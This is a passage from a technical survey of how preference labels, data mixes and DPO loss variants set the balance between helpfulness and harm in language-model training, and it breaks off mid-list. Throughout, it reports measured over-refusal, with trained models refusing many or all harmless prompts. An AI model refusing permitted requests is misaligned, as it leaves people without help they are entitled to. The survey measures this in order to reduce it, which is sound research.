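The pessimistic score reduced the preference for harmful answers to 13.4%, while the average of the same distribution gave 32.1%, which is worse than the standard reward model. In the version that uses a normal distribution, the pessimistic score is μ − 2.33σ, which is an explicit penalty on disagreement with a weight of 2.33. The developer chose that weight, and nothing in the labels supports one value over another.

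A penalty on disagreement also affects responses that people disagree about for harmless reasons. In samples of disputed pairs, Zhang and colleagues found that length was a cause of disagreement in 38% of pairs from MultiPref and 44% from HelpSteer2. Whether to comply or refuse was a cause in only 5% and 4%, respectively.

Distributional learning doesn't overcome the impossibility result either, because two populations that produce identical labels also produce identical distributions. It is more convincing as a way to detect mixed criteria. In the version that uses normal distributions, differences between responses explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness labels and 77% for the harmlessness labels, but only 53% for the combined set.

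### One overall question or two separate ones

If a preference label doesn't show which criterion the annotator used, a developer can record it by asking about each goal separately. Dai and colleagues compared separate questions with a single overall question on responses from the first round of Safe RLHF. Annotators agreed with each other on 69.00% of helpfulness comparisons and 66.53% of safety comparisons when asked separately, and on 61.65% of comparisons when asked the overall question. Researchers who checked a tenth of the labels approved at least 90% of the separate judgements but fewer than 80% of the overall ones.

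A policy trained on the overall labels became much more helpful, but its harmlessness improved far less than under Safe RLHF. The two policies differed in training algorithm as well as labels, so the agreement figures are better evidence about the questions themselves.

Lower agreement can also reflect real differences in how annotators weigh helpfulness against harm. Two annotators can agree that the full fireworks answer is more helpful and more harmful, yet disagree about which answer is better. Separate questions about helpfulness and harm avoid this disagreement because they don't ask about the trade-off, but someone still has to set it afterwards through a penalty weight or a limit on harm.

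Overall judgements are useful because the right balance can depend on the situation. In the earlier example, the full and cautious fireworks answers tie at λ = 2. Suppose each answer's scores are the same in two conversations, one where the user has described a licensed display and one where the user has complained at length about a neighbour. An annotator may choose the full answer in the first and the cautious answer in the second. No fixed λ can produce both choices, because it ranks the answers the same way in both conversations. A reward model trained on overall choices can learn the difference, because its input includes the conversation.

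A developer who prefers separate scores could reply that the fault may lie in the harm score rather than the fixed weight, since a good cost model would give the answer a higher harm score in the conversation about the neighbour. This reply works when context changes how much harm an answer is likely to do, but less well when context changes how much a goal matters or whether anything should be allowed to offset it.

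Zhou and colleagues argue that the same question can often be a harmless request for information in one setting and a privacy problem in another. They also criticize overall preference scores, because a model that never learns the reasons for a choice may not learn how to resolve the next conflict. Their argument supports identifying which goals apply before weighing them, which neither kind of label does by itself.

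The MultiPref dataset has overall preferences as well as separate ones for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness on the same pairs of responses. A developer could use these labels to estimate how much harm annotators were willing to accept for extra helpfulness, and check whether that amount varies with the type of request.

### Labels that record strength or reasons

Whitfill and Slocum collected the missing information about stakes by asking for amounts of money. Five annotators stated how much they would pay to replace one response with another, across more than 25,000 pairs. By the annotators' own account, this took about 6% to 10% longer than simply choosing. Training then uses a variant of DPO that fits the difference in implicit reward to the stated amount $w$:

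$$\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-w\right)^2$$

The impossibility results do not apply to numbers like these. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that fitting numerical values by least squares recovers average utility even when there is hidden context. But the values must be comparable between people. Whitfill and Slocum divided each annotator's amounts by their standard deviation, which corrects for people who habitually name large sums but also removes real differences in how much people care. The annotators did not pay anything, so the amounts may not match what they would really pay.

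In a small test, annotators chose between two models that differed on only three prompts. The new method favoured the model they preferred in 90.3% of 401 cases, against 83.3% for DPO. The researchers also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the full dataset with each method. On held-out pairs, the two methods produced the preferred response about equally often, at 51.6% for the new method and 51.1% for DPO. Weighting each pair by the stated payment widened the gap, with 56.7% for the new method and 52.8% for DPO. On pairs that differed only in style, the new method did worse than DPO, at 55.6% against 66.7%. One would expect this pattern from a method that concentrates on important differences, but the results don't isolate trade-offs between helpfulness and harm.

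*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) tested signals of preference strength that are easier to collect. The method ranks a group of comparisons from strongest to weakest preference and trains the reward model's score gaps to follow that order. On MultiPref, using agreement among the four annotators as the signal raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, by 3.0 points. Using the annotators' own ratings of each preference as slight or clear raised it by only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Response time worked poorly, perhaps because annotators also had to answer other questions about each pair.

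Agreement among labelers makes the reward model more accurate, but it doesn't measure how much a choice matters. In the 60/40 example, agreement is the same however severe the harm is, and a spelling correction that everyone prefers would have higher agreement.

*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) describes labels that compare two preferences and record which is stronger. Such a label could resolve the trade-off in Whitfill and Slocum's example by recording that the medical improvement matters more than the stylistic one. But the paper's instructions to its language model annotators define a strong preference as one where the chosen response is clearly better. An annotator following them might rate an obvious spelling correction and an obvious medical correction the same.

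Larger datasets now routinely include the strength of each preference and the reasons for it. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected over 40,000 pairs, with a rating from −3 to 3 and a reason of one or two sentences from each annotator. They removed potentially unsafe prompts and responses, along with pairs on which annotators disagreed widely. This filtering probably produces a cleaner reward model, but it leaves little evidence about how people trade helpfulness against harm.

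Annotators' written reasons may not be their real ones either. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) used a language model to classify annotators' explanations and found that 90.1% mentioned qualities close to helpfulness, such as correctness, while only 5.9% mentioned style. The instructions had told annotators to focus on substance, so the explanations may partly reflect what annotators thought they were supposed to write. Zhang and colleagues found that length contributed to 44% of disputes in HelpSteer2, which also suggests that the explanations leave out some real reasons, although they looked only at pairs on which annotators disagreed.

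Evidence that training on reasons helps is also limited so far. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test on agents' sequences of actions, not on text. Three annotators compared the resulting behaviour without knowing which method had produced it. Adding labelled reasons to the plain preference loss raised the share of comparisons won from 33.1% to 65.4% in one setting and from 23.1% to 66.6% in another. But a regularization term without reasons did better, at 68.3% and 81.8%, and adding reasons to it gave 67.2% and 80.0%.

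## How the mix of preference data sets the balance

Each label marks the preferred answer in a comparison, and the mix of the dataset determines how many comparisons of each kind the model learns from. If a model trained on preferences alone refuses too often or gives too many harmful answers, the developer can change the share of safety pairs, the share of harmless requests that look risky, the way the pairs are built, or the judge that labels them.

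Most published sweeps over data mixes used supervised fine-tuning on single example answers. DPO learns from the difference between a preferred answer and a rejected one, so a developer can't simply reuse a supervised ratio for preference pairs. Still, the supervised sweeps show how much the mix can change a model's behavior.

### Training on refusals alone

In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (August 2026), Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna fine-tuned five Arabic-capable models on supervised examples in which every answer was a refusal. They then tested the models on 10,823 harmless and 1,254 harmful prompts. Each cell below gives the share of harmless prompts refused, then the share of harmful prompts refused.

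| Training step | ALLaM 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.3% / 86.0% | 10.4% / 79.9% | 8.2% / 70.0% |
| 5 | 30.0% / 92.3% | 26.5% / 92.7% | 9.4% / 74.2% |
| 10 | 99.9% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 18.4% / 92.0% |
| 20 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 65.6% / 99.7% |
| 100 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 94.9% / 100% |

Each step used 32 examples, so 320 refusals were enough to make Llama refuse practically everything.

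Qwen's result at step 10 almost matched the 18.6% and 92.4% it reached with the best mix of helpful answers and refusals the researchers found. The helpful examples seem to have mattered mainly because they kept over-refusal from rising further. Without them, ten more steps raised it to 65.6%.

López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, found much the same with Qwen3-8B, although their refusals covered only manipulative political requests. Unsafe responses on three general safety tests fell from 26.26% to 0.14%. But over-refusal, which a team measuring only harmful answers would have missed, rose from 2% to 74% on XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts that contain alarming words or topics.

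### Adding harmless requests that look risky

The usual remedy is to add requests that sound dangerous but aren't, each with a helpful answer. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, published a sweep of such mixes in November, again with supervised examples. They started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model that had no safety training. After training on 1,200 safety examples alone, it gave unsafe answers to 0.85% of harmful validation prompts and refused 12.0% of harmless ones. They then tested every combination of three amounts of safety data and five amounts of over-refusal data. Each cell gives the unsafe rate, then the over-refusal rate.

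| Safety examples | 600 over-refusal examples | 800 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.90% / 3.2% | 1.95% / 2.0% | 1.55% / 2.2% | 1.60% / 1.2% | 1.50% / 1.0% |
| 1,200 | 1.45% / 4.0% | 1.45% / 2.8% | 1.10% / 2.8% | 1.10% / 1.4% | 1.20% / 1.8% |
| 1,400 | 1.15% / 5.0% | 1.10% / 2.4% | 1.10% / 4.2% | 1.10% / 2.0% | 1.05% / 1.6% |

The team chose 1,200 of each. Compared with safety data alone, this mix cut over-refusal from 12.0% to 1.4% and raised the unsafe rate by only a quarter of a percentage point. But there is little evidence for choosing it over the mixes in neighbouring cells. With only 500 harmless validation prompts, the difference between 1.4% and 1.8% is two refusals.

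The low rates also didn't carry over to tests outside the validation set. On five independent tests of over-refusal, the final model refused between 10.5% and 51.9% of harmless prompts, averaging 27.7%. The harmless validation prompts came from the same source as the training prompts and went through the same rewriting process, which probably made them easy. The researchers had also adjusted the training settings after the sweep.

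On these outside tests, models trained on 2,400 examples of one kind did well on one measure and badly on the other. Safety data alone gave an unsafe rate of 2.1% and an over-refusal rate of 56.5%, while over-refusal data alone gave 27.4% and 18.1%. The even mix gave 4.4% and 27.7%, which is better on both measures than the midpoint between those two models. The model seems to learn to tell harmful requests from harmless ones only when it trains on both kinds of data.

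López-Ávila and colleagues took this idea further by rewriting each harmful prompt as two close variants, one that the model should refuse and one that it should answer. Training on these prompt pairs was still supervised. Adding this data cut over-refusal on held-out harmless variants from 32.94% to 4.16%. Refusal of the harmful variants also fell, from 91.88% to 87.72%, so over-refusal dropped about seven points for each point of refusal lost. The compared datasets differed in other ways too, so the prompt pairs may not explain all of the change.

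*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, October 2026) describes upsetting the balance by accident. While training a Brazilian-Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters, the team increased their harmful prompts from 50 to 465, which gave them 1,539 refusal examples, but left the number of general examples at 200. The general share of the mix fell from about 49% to 10.6%, and over-refusal nearly doubled, to 50%. Raising the general examples to 1,700 reduced over-refusal to 23.5%, and adding more helpful answers to sensitive requests reduced it to 11.8%.

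They then varied the general share from 10% to 60% in supervised training. Out of 34 harmless prompts, the model refused 11 at a share of 10%, 3 at 40%, 2 at 50% and 4 at 60%. Out of 16 harmful prompts, it refused all of them at shares up to 30% and 14 or 15 above that. Menezes and colleagues recommend 40%. The initial fall in over-refusal is convincing, but the rise at 60% is only two prompts, with one training run per point. They also kept the number of refusal examples constant, so the dataset grew from about 2,000 to about 4,500 examples as the share increased, and some of the effect may come from longer training.

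Their released model, with a general share of 48.3%, still performed well on a larger test, refusing 97.2% of 218 harmful prompts and 9.2% of 184 harmless ones.

### Why a good ratio does not carry over

Zbib and colleagues trained their five models on several mixes of helpful answers and refusals. Each cell again shows the share of harmless prompts refused, then the share of harmful prompts refused.

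| Model | Before training | 5% refusals | 20% refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 19.4% / 86.2% | 17.7% / 92.4% | 25.8% / 94.7% |
| Fanar 9B | 28.8% / 74.7% | 8.6% / 79.0% | 13.3% / 86.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.6% / 79.6% | 26.1% / 93.5% | 34.9% / 96.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 9.5% / 71.1% | 22.6% / 92.0% | 32.4% / 95.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.3% / 69.9% | 18.8% / 92.0% | 27.8% / 95.8% |

With 5% refusals in the preference data, four models refused more than 90% of harmful prompts. Fanar reached about 90% only with 20% refusals, and not in every run. The same data cut Fanar's over-refusal by 20 points while raising Llama's by 15.

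The trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and over-refusing harmless ones also differs between models. Raising the target from 90% to 95% refusal of harmful prompts increased over-refusal by 7.8 points for the smaller Qwen model and 23.4 for ALLaM. No mix the researchers tried got Fanar to 95%. Differences of a few points in these results mean little, because the automatic judge agreed with human labels only 88.7% of the time. In an audited sample, it counted 16.7% of harmless prompts as refused, while people counted 23.3%.

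One likely reason for the differences is that an example changes a model little if the model already behaves as the example shows. In supervised training, the update is small when the model already gives the example answer a high probability. The same thousand safety examples may therefore change one model much more than another.

In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on seven ordinary tasks, which weakened its safety training, and added a 1% share of safety examples to limit the damage. When they chose these examples at random, 59.2% of attacks succeeded on average. The rate fell to 13.7% when they kept the same share but used the model's internal activations to pick examples for which its own answer was furthest from a safe one.

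The effect of a ratio also depends on how long training lasts. With 30% refusals, ALLaM's over-refusal fell from 39.9% to 19.5% between steps 50 and 200, while Llama's rose from 35.1% to 42.4%. Zbib and colleagues did not train every mix for the same amount of time, so even within one model their sweep doesn't isolate the ratio's effect.

The 2,400 examples from the November sweep also produced a different balance on a second model. Qwen3.5-9B had an unsafe rate of 9.7% and an over-refusal rate of 15.9%, compared with 4.4% and 27.7% for Llama. The same dataset therefore gives a more cautious balance on Llama, with fewer unsafe responses but more over-refusal.

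The same preference dataset can have different side effects on different models. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) ran DPO on five public datasets with fixed training settings. One dataset, which consists entirely of code, raised scores on HumanEval, a programming test, by about 12 points for both a Llama and a Qwen model. But on a test of science questions, the Llama model's score fell by 9.9 points while the Qwen model's rose by 0.3. Testing the dataset only on Qwen would not have revealed the drop.

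### When the mix consists of preference pairs

After the supervised stage, Zbib and colleagues ran DPO on 10,000 harmful and 10,000 harmless prompts. For harmful prompts, they always ranked a refusal above a harmful answer. For harmless prompts, they tried two kinds of preference pairs. One ranked two helpful answers against each other, and the other ranked a helpful answer above a refusal. The table leaves out Fanar because they only estimated its second result.

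| Model | Before DPO | Two helpful answers | Helpful answer over refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 16.5% / 92.3% | 17.3% / 88.0% | 16.3% / 88.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 22.0% / 92.8% | 28.3% / 94.5% | 31.3% / 96.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 22.6% / 92.8% | 17.8% / 85.7% | 17.9% / 86.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.6% / 92.4% | 14.7% / 90.3% | 13.8% / 89.4% |

Using the same pairs, DPO made Llama more cautious and the two Qwen models less cautious. More surprisingly, how the pairs were constructed hardly mattered. Pairs that explicitly penalize refusing a harmless request changed over-refusal by a point or less in three models and raised it by three points in Llama, although they should have reduced it. Perhaps the models rarely refused these prompts to begin with, leaving little over-refusal to correct. Pairs built from risky-looking requests might have done more.

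The DPO results were also unstable. Two Llama runs that were meant to differ in the order of the training file ended with over-refusal rates of 29.5% and 74.8%. The software reshuffled the data, so the file order may not have caused the gap, and each version was run only once.

Menezes and colleagues tried DPO three times on versions of Manacá that still answered harmful requests, and it failed each time. The first attempt used pairs from an existing dataset, and the third used about 28,400 pairs from other developers. The second is the most informative because its pairs contrasted good refusals with harmful answers that the model itself had written. By the end of training in that attempt, the model ranked almost every pair correctly, with an average gap in implicit reward of 1.03, but it still refused none of 16 held-out harmful prompts.

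DPO can make the preferred refusals much more likely while the model still almost never produces them. Their implicit reward had risen to 0.85 at β = 0.1, which means their log-probability had risen by 8.5. A refusal was therefore about 4,900 times as likely as before. If the starting model would have produced that refusal once in a billion attempts, the trained model would produce it about five times in a million. The increase can also come from tokens late in the refusal, which don't matter if the model never begins to refuse.

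Supervised training raises the probability of the refusal, including its first words, which finally worked for Manacá. The Arabic models had already learned to refuse before DPO began, which may be why DPO could change their behavior. Whatever the reason, the training margin is a poor indicator of the balance, so a developer has to sample the model's answers to see it.

### Building and labelling the pairs

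Developers now tend to build separate preference pairs for separate goals. In *LLM-jp-4*, Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) describe two open Japanese models trained with supervised fine-tuning and then DPO, with no reinforcement learning. For each prompt, they sampled four answers from the supervised model and used another model, gpt-oss-120b, to score them. Answers to most prompts were scored for helpfulness from 1 to 10, and answers to prompts from a safety collection were scored for safety from 1 to 5. They then paired the highest-scoring answer, as the preferred one, with the lowest-scoring answer, as the rejected one.

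They kept a helpfulness pair only if the best answer scored above 6 and the gap was at least 2 points. For safety pairs, these thresholds were 3 and 1. A harmful prompt produces no pair if its four answers are all equally safe or all unsafe, so the number of safety pairs depends on how often the model is inconsistent. Safety pairs made up 0.8% of the total for the 8-billion-parameter model (1,193 of 154,561) and 0.9% for the larger one. The report has no run with a different share, so it doesn't show whether this was enough.

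*Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 100,000 preference pairs for a 1.9-billion-parameter model from the Chinese video company Bilibili. For writing prompts, a reward model scored the answers. For instruction following, people built and labelled the pairs. The safety data paired a refusal with the model's own answer.

For the safety pairs, they compared refusals written by people with refusals the model produced when its system prompt told it to refuse. Training on the human-written refusals raised the refusal rate too far and made the model forget other skills, while training on the model's own refusals did not. They attribute this to the human-written text being improbable under the model. Their example suggests another reason. The model's own refusal names the virus the user asked about, but the human-written one is a stock apology that would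 fit any question, so a policy can learn to give it without learning when it is appropriate.

The report has no figures for this comparison, but López-Ávila and colleagues measured something similar for helpful answers in supervised training. When they replaced answers from an outside source with the model's own verified answers, over-refusal on XSTest fell from 15.2% to 5.2%.

The balance also depends on who or what judges the answers. Djuhera and colleagues used an independent reward model to score both answers in every pair of their five datasets. In four of the datasets, it agreed with the recorded preference only 70% to 80% of the time. Switching to that judge would therefore reverse 20% to 30% of the labels in those datasets, even though the prompts and answers stayed the same. Many of those pairs may be close calls, and the reward model may be wrong. But if two judges differ consistently,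 for example in how much they favor detail or caution, policies trained on their labels will differ in the same way.

### How a small difference in length grows

Length is the clearest case of an unintended trade-off. In the dialogue data that Park and colleagues used in 2024, preferred answers were only about 5% longer than rejected ones, but ordinary DPO produced answers about twice as long as those in the data.

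A small β amplifies a slight preference for length just as it amplified the 60/40 split between complying and refusing. If the longer of two otherwise equal answers wins 55% of comparisons, then at β = 0.1 a policy that initially chose the longer answer half the time ends up choosing it 88% of the time. The loss doesn't specify a length at which this should stop, and a fixed set of pairs doesn't directly correct answers longer than any it contains.

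For LLM-jp-4, Liu and colleagues dropped every pair in which one final answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. This removes the most extreme pairs, but a dataset in which the preferred answer is always 40% longer would still pass. Their helpfulness score also counts depth, which probably favours longer answers. Balancing how often the longer and shorter answers are preferred would address any bias towards length more directly. But they used a fairly high β of 0.5, which should limit how far any remaining bias can move the policy.

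Li and colleagues at Bilibili report that their instruction-following pairs succeeded in controlling length. Such pairs can teach a model to obey a request for a short answer. When the user hasn't asked for a particular length, the length of the model's answer depends instead on the lengths in all the other pairs.

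## Writing the penalty into the preference loss

A developer who trains with DPO can also leave the preference pairs as they are and add the length penalty to the loss. People's choices still determine what counts as quality, but the developer sets how heavily to penalize length, harm or some other unwanted property. In theory, the best policy is then the same as in reinforcement learning with the penalty subtracted from the reward.

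### A length penalty becomes a margin

Park and colleagues worked this out for length in 2024, in four steps.

1. Subtract α points per token from the reward in the KL-penalized objective, which becomes $\mathbb{E}[r(x,y) - \alpha|y|] - \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$, where $|y|$ is the length of the response.
2. Write down the exact solution, with $r - \alpha|y|$ in place of $r$:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{(r(x,y) - \alpha|y|)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

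3. Take logarithms and solve for the original reward:

$$r(x,y) = \alpha|y| + \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \log Z(x)\big]$$

4. Substitute this into the Bradley–Terry loss. $Z(x)$ cancels as before, which leaves

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} + \alpha\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big)\right)$$

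The only change from ordinary DPO is the last term, a margin of α times the difference in length. The margin is needed because the labels reflect $r$, including any preference people have for long answers, while the policy should be optimal for $r - \alpha|y|$.

Suppose α is 0.01, the winning answer has 150 tokens and the losing answer has 50, so the margin is 1. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model and the implicit rewards are tied. Ordinary DPO gives the observed choice a probability of 50% and updates the policy in proportion to the remaining 0.50. With the margin, the probability is already 73%, because length explains part of the choice, and the update shrinks to 0.27. If the 50-token answer had won instead, the margin would be −1 and the update would be 0.73, or 2.7 times as large as when the longer answer wins.

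An α of 0.01 per token is equivalent to a λ of 1 per 100 tokens. If one answer is 100 tokens longer than the other and 73% of annotators choose it, the margin accounts for the whole preference, and the policy keeps the reference model's odds. If only 60% choose it, a policy that started with even odds between the two answers gives the longer one 0.3% of the time at β = 0.1, compared with 98% under ordinary DPO.

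This equivalence requires enough labels to show how often each kind of answer wins. Most datasets have one label per pair, and a flexible network can keep lowering the loss on that pair by widening the gap, whatever the margin. The margin then works more like a separate learning rate for each pair, which is how Park and colleagues interpret it.

They trained the same 2.8-billion-parameter model as in their tests of β and had GPT-4 compare its answers with the preferred answers in the data. With the penalty, models trained at small values of β wrote answers about as long as those from ordinary DPO at β = 0.5. At this matched length, their win rates were close to 20 points higher on dialogue and 15 points higher on summaries. But at the same β, adding the penalty shortened the answers without significantly changing the win rate. The gain came from using a small β, which let the model move further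 from the reference model, without the usual growth in length.

The paper is unclear about how large the penalty was. It gives α for the summaries as 0.05 in one place and as 0.2 and 0.5 in another. At 0.05, a summary ten tokens longer is worth the penalty if 62% of annotators prefer it, but at 0.5, 99% would have to prefer it.

### Other goals as margins

The same algebra works for any goal that has a score. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, call the general method multi-objective direct preference optimization (MODPO). With a weight of $w$ on the goal that people compared and $1-w$ on a second goal with score $s$, the loss is

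$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{w}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right] - \frac{1-w}{w}\big[s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big]\right)$$

Setting $s$ to the negative of the length gives Park and colleagues' loss, with $\alpha = (1-w)/w$ and a rescaled β. Now suppose $s$ is a safety score for the two fireworks answers. The full answer is one point more helpful and half a point less safe, so at $w = 1/3$ the margin is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, which cancels the helpfulness gap, as λ = 2 did in reinforcement learning.

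Unlike the data-mix weight γ, $w$ lets a developer state an exchange rate, provided the scores have a known scale.

In their safety experiment, Zhou and colleagues first trained a harmlessness score model on BeaverTails comparisons, then trained policies on the helpfulness comparisons. The score model can be reused for every weighting, but each weighting needs its own policy. The resulting fronts were at least as good as those from reinforcement learning on a weighted sum of rewards, and took about a third of the computing. The method needs one set of comparisons, but if none is available, responses can be labelled at random. Random labels contain no information about quality, so the policy then learns only from the other scores.

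### Reordering pairs by safety

MODPO still needs a score model. *SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses yes-or-no safety labels instead, and trains without a reward model, a cost model or sampling. Its starting goal is that the policy should never give an unsafe response, which is stricter than Safe RLHF's limit on average cost. In effect, every unsafe response has a reward of minus infinity, so any safe response ranks above it.

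That rule is simple enough to apply directly to the data. If the more helpful response is safe, SafeDPO keeps the pair. If the more helpful response is unsafe and the other is safe, it swaps winner and loser. If both are unsafe, it discards the pair. It then runs DPO with one extra parameter, Δ, which it subtracts from the implicit reward gap when a pair has one safe and one unsafe response.

If the safe response already leads by 3 points, the pair's update has a weight of 0.05 without the margin. With Δ = 5, the weight is 0.88, so training keeps widening the gap.

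Kim and colleagues prove that Δ leaves the best policy unchanged, because the ideal gap between a safe and an unsafe response is already infinite. Δ therefore doesn't set an exchange rate, as α does. Training is finite, however, so Δ can still affect the results. Values from 0 to 20 all gave a high share of safe responses, but helpfulness fell at Δ = 50. Adding the same margin to ordinary DPO without reordering the pairs was much less effective, so most of the effect comes from the reordering.

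The proofs assume that rewards are bounded and that the reference model gives safe responses some minimum probability on every prompt. The second assumption is reasonable, since a refusal is nearly always possible. The proofs also assume that the safety labels are correct. If an annotator wrongly marks a harmless answer as unsafe, training pushes its probability towards zero, however helpful it is.

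Kim and colleagues compared SafeDPO with their own run of Safe RLHF. Both started from an Alpaca-7B model fine-tuned on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, which has about 27,000 training pairs. Five people then judged 200 responses from each model. SafeDPO is a much simpler method but did about as well, scoring 0.943 for safety and 0.499 for helpfulness, compared with 0.932 and 0.497 for Safe RLHF. The starting model scored 0.43 for safety and 0.868 for helpfulness, so both methods greatly reduced helpfulness.

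GPT-4 rated SafeDPO as the most helpful model, which suggests that GPT-4 counts safety as helpfulness on these prompts, so the human scores are the better measure of helpfulness.

A clearer difference appeared on XSTest, which has 200 unsafe prompts as well as the 250 safe ones.

| Training | Safe prompts refused (%) | Harmless answers to unsafe prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness pairs | 0 | 14.5 |
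| Same, without pairs that have an unsafe winner | 0.4 | 26.5 |
| DPO on harmlessness pairs | 4.0 | 81.5 |
| Safe RLHF | 3.2 | 84.5 |
| SafeDPO | 12.4 | 100 |

Compared with Safe RLHF, SafeDPO gave 31 fewer unsafe answers and refused 23 more safe prompts, counting partial refusals. A developer who finds this too cautious has no weight to lower, since Δ doesn't control the trade-off. They would have to change what counts as unsafe or change the data.

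### Giving each pair a target

SafeDPO gets no training signal from pairs in which both responses are unsafe. *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization* (BFPO; Zhang, Torr and colleagues, 2025) uses these pairs too. BFPO sets a target for the implicit reward gap between the more and less helpful responses, and penalizes the squared difference between the gap and the target. The table lists the targets under the paper's settings, next to SafeDPO's treatment of the same pairs.

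| More helpful response | Less helpful response | SafeDPO | BFPO target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | Keep, with margin | +1 |
| Safe | Safe | Keep | +0.5 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Discard | −0.5 |
| Unsafe | Safe | Swap, with margin | −1 |

The third target is negative because a detailed harmful answer is worse than a vague one. All four targets are finite, so training stops widening a gap once it reaches its target. But the method uses a β of 0.01, so even a gap of 0.5 changes the log-odds by 50.

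Zhang and colleagues prove that a version of these targets is equivalent to maximizing a product of safety and helpfulness, each with a constant added. This product resembles the reward OpenAI used for GPT-5. The proof assumes that the pairs come from the policy being trained, but the pairs in the main experiment came from public datasets.

That experiment trained Mistral-7B on 30,000 helpfulness pairs and 30,000 safety pairs. AlpacaEval measured helpfulness, and a classifier judged responses to requests for harmful content.

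| Training | AlpacaEval score | Harmless responses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on safety pairs only | 4.34 | 96.91 |
| DPO on both sets | 14.71 | 39.71 |
| Squared loss with the same target for every pair | 13.15 | 89.76 |
| Reinforcement learning with a public reward model | 10.83 | 64.88 |
| BFPO | 13.33 | 95.24 |

BFPO comes close to the safety-only model on harmlessness and scores about three times as high on AlpacaEval. However, the plain squared loss, which has no special safety targets, gives most of the same advantage over DPO. Those targets account for at most 5.5 of the 55.5 points. The reinforcement learning baseline was weak because Zhang and colleagues used an existing reward model that barely distinguished between responses. None of these tests measures over-refusal.

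### Keeping a multiplier

Developers who want a limit on average harm can combine DPO with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$. An early version, from Liu, Zheng and Sun's *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), scores each response with a reward model $r$ and a cost model $c$, relabels the pairs according to $r - \lambda c$, and runs ordinary DPO. It then adjusts $\lambda$ according to the policy's average cost and repeats.

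With a cost limit of zero, λ = 0.4 gave an average reward of 4.26 at an average cost of −0.58, while λ = 1 gave 2.90 and −9.47. Liu and colleagues call the first result optimal. But the standard deviation of its cost was 16.7, so if costs were roughly normally distributed, almost half of the responses at λ = 0.4 were unsafe. A limit on the average cost can allow this whether the developer trains with DPO or reinforcement learning.

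Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, removed the separate reward model. They first run DPO on helpfulness pairs and use the resulting model $\pi_{\text{help}}$ as a source of implicit rewards. They then train on harmlessness pairs. When the terms are written out, the original reference model cancels and the loss becomes

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{\lambda}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y_s \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{help}}(y_s \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_h \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{help}}(y_h \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

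where $y_s$ is the safer response and $y_h$ the more harmful one. This is ordinary DPO on harmlessness pairs, with the helpful model as the reference and a strength of β/λ. A developer who runs DPO for helpfulness at β = 0.1, and then for safety at 0.05 with the helpful model as reference, has therefore chosen a λ of 2, perhaps without knowing it.

To update λ, the algorithm needs the average cost of the policy's current responses, which the preference pairs can't supply. It has to sample new responses and have people or a cost model judge them. In their experiments, Du and colleagues used Safe RLHF's cost model for 20 training steps, which took less than an hour.

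With λ fixed at 2, 3 or 4, Du and colleagues' models beat SafeDPO on the Safe RLHF test prompts but did worse than the final Safe RLHF model. The SafeDPO result needs some caution because Du and colleagues skipped the initial fine-tuning on the dataset Kim and colleagues used. The Safe RLHF result does not contradict the tie Kim and colleagues reported, because the final Safe RLHF model had three rounds of new data.

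The evidence for the adaptive λ is harder to interpret. Loosening the cost limit from 1.495 to 1.5 raised the average reward from −10.0 to −4.3, which looks more like unstable training than a real trade-off. In the same test, the model trained with their chosen limit of 1.495 exceeded it, with an average cost of 3.0. The model with λ fixed at 3 did better on both measures, with a cost of −10.6 and a reward of 0.1. This is hard to reconcile with their report that adapting λ worked much better than fixing it at 2.

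### Goals in open conflict

These methods all combine the goals into one loss. Chen and colleagues instead keep a separate DPO loss for each goal and change how training combines their gradients, the directions in which each loss changes fastest. A plain weighted sum can improve the favoured goal while making the other worse. Their method, reward-free alignment for conflicting objectives (RACO), corrects each update in three steps.

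1. Average the gradients using the developer's weights.
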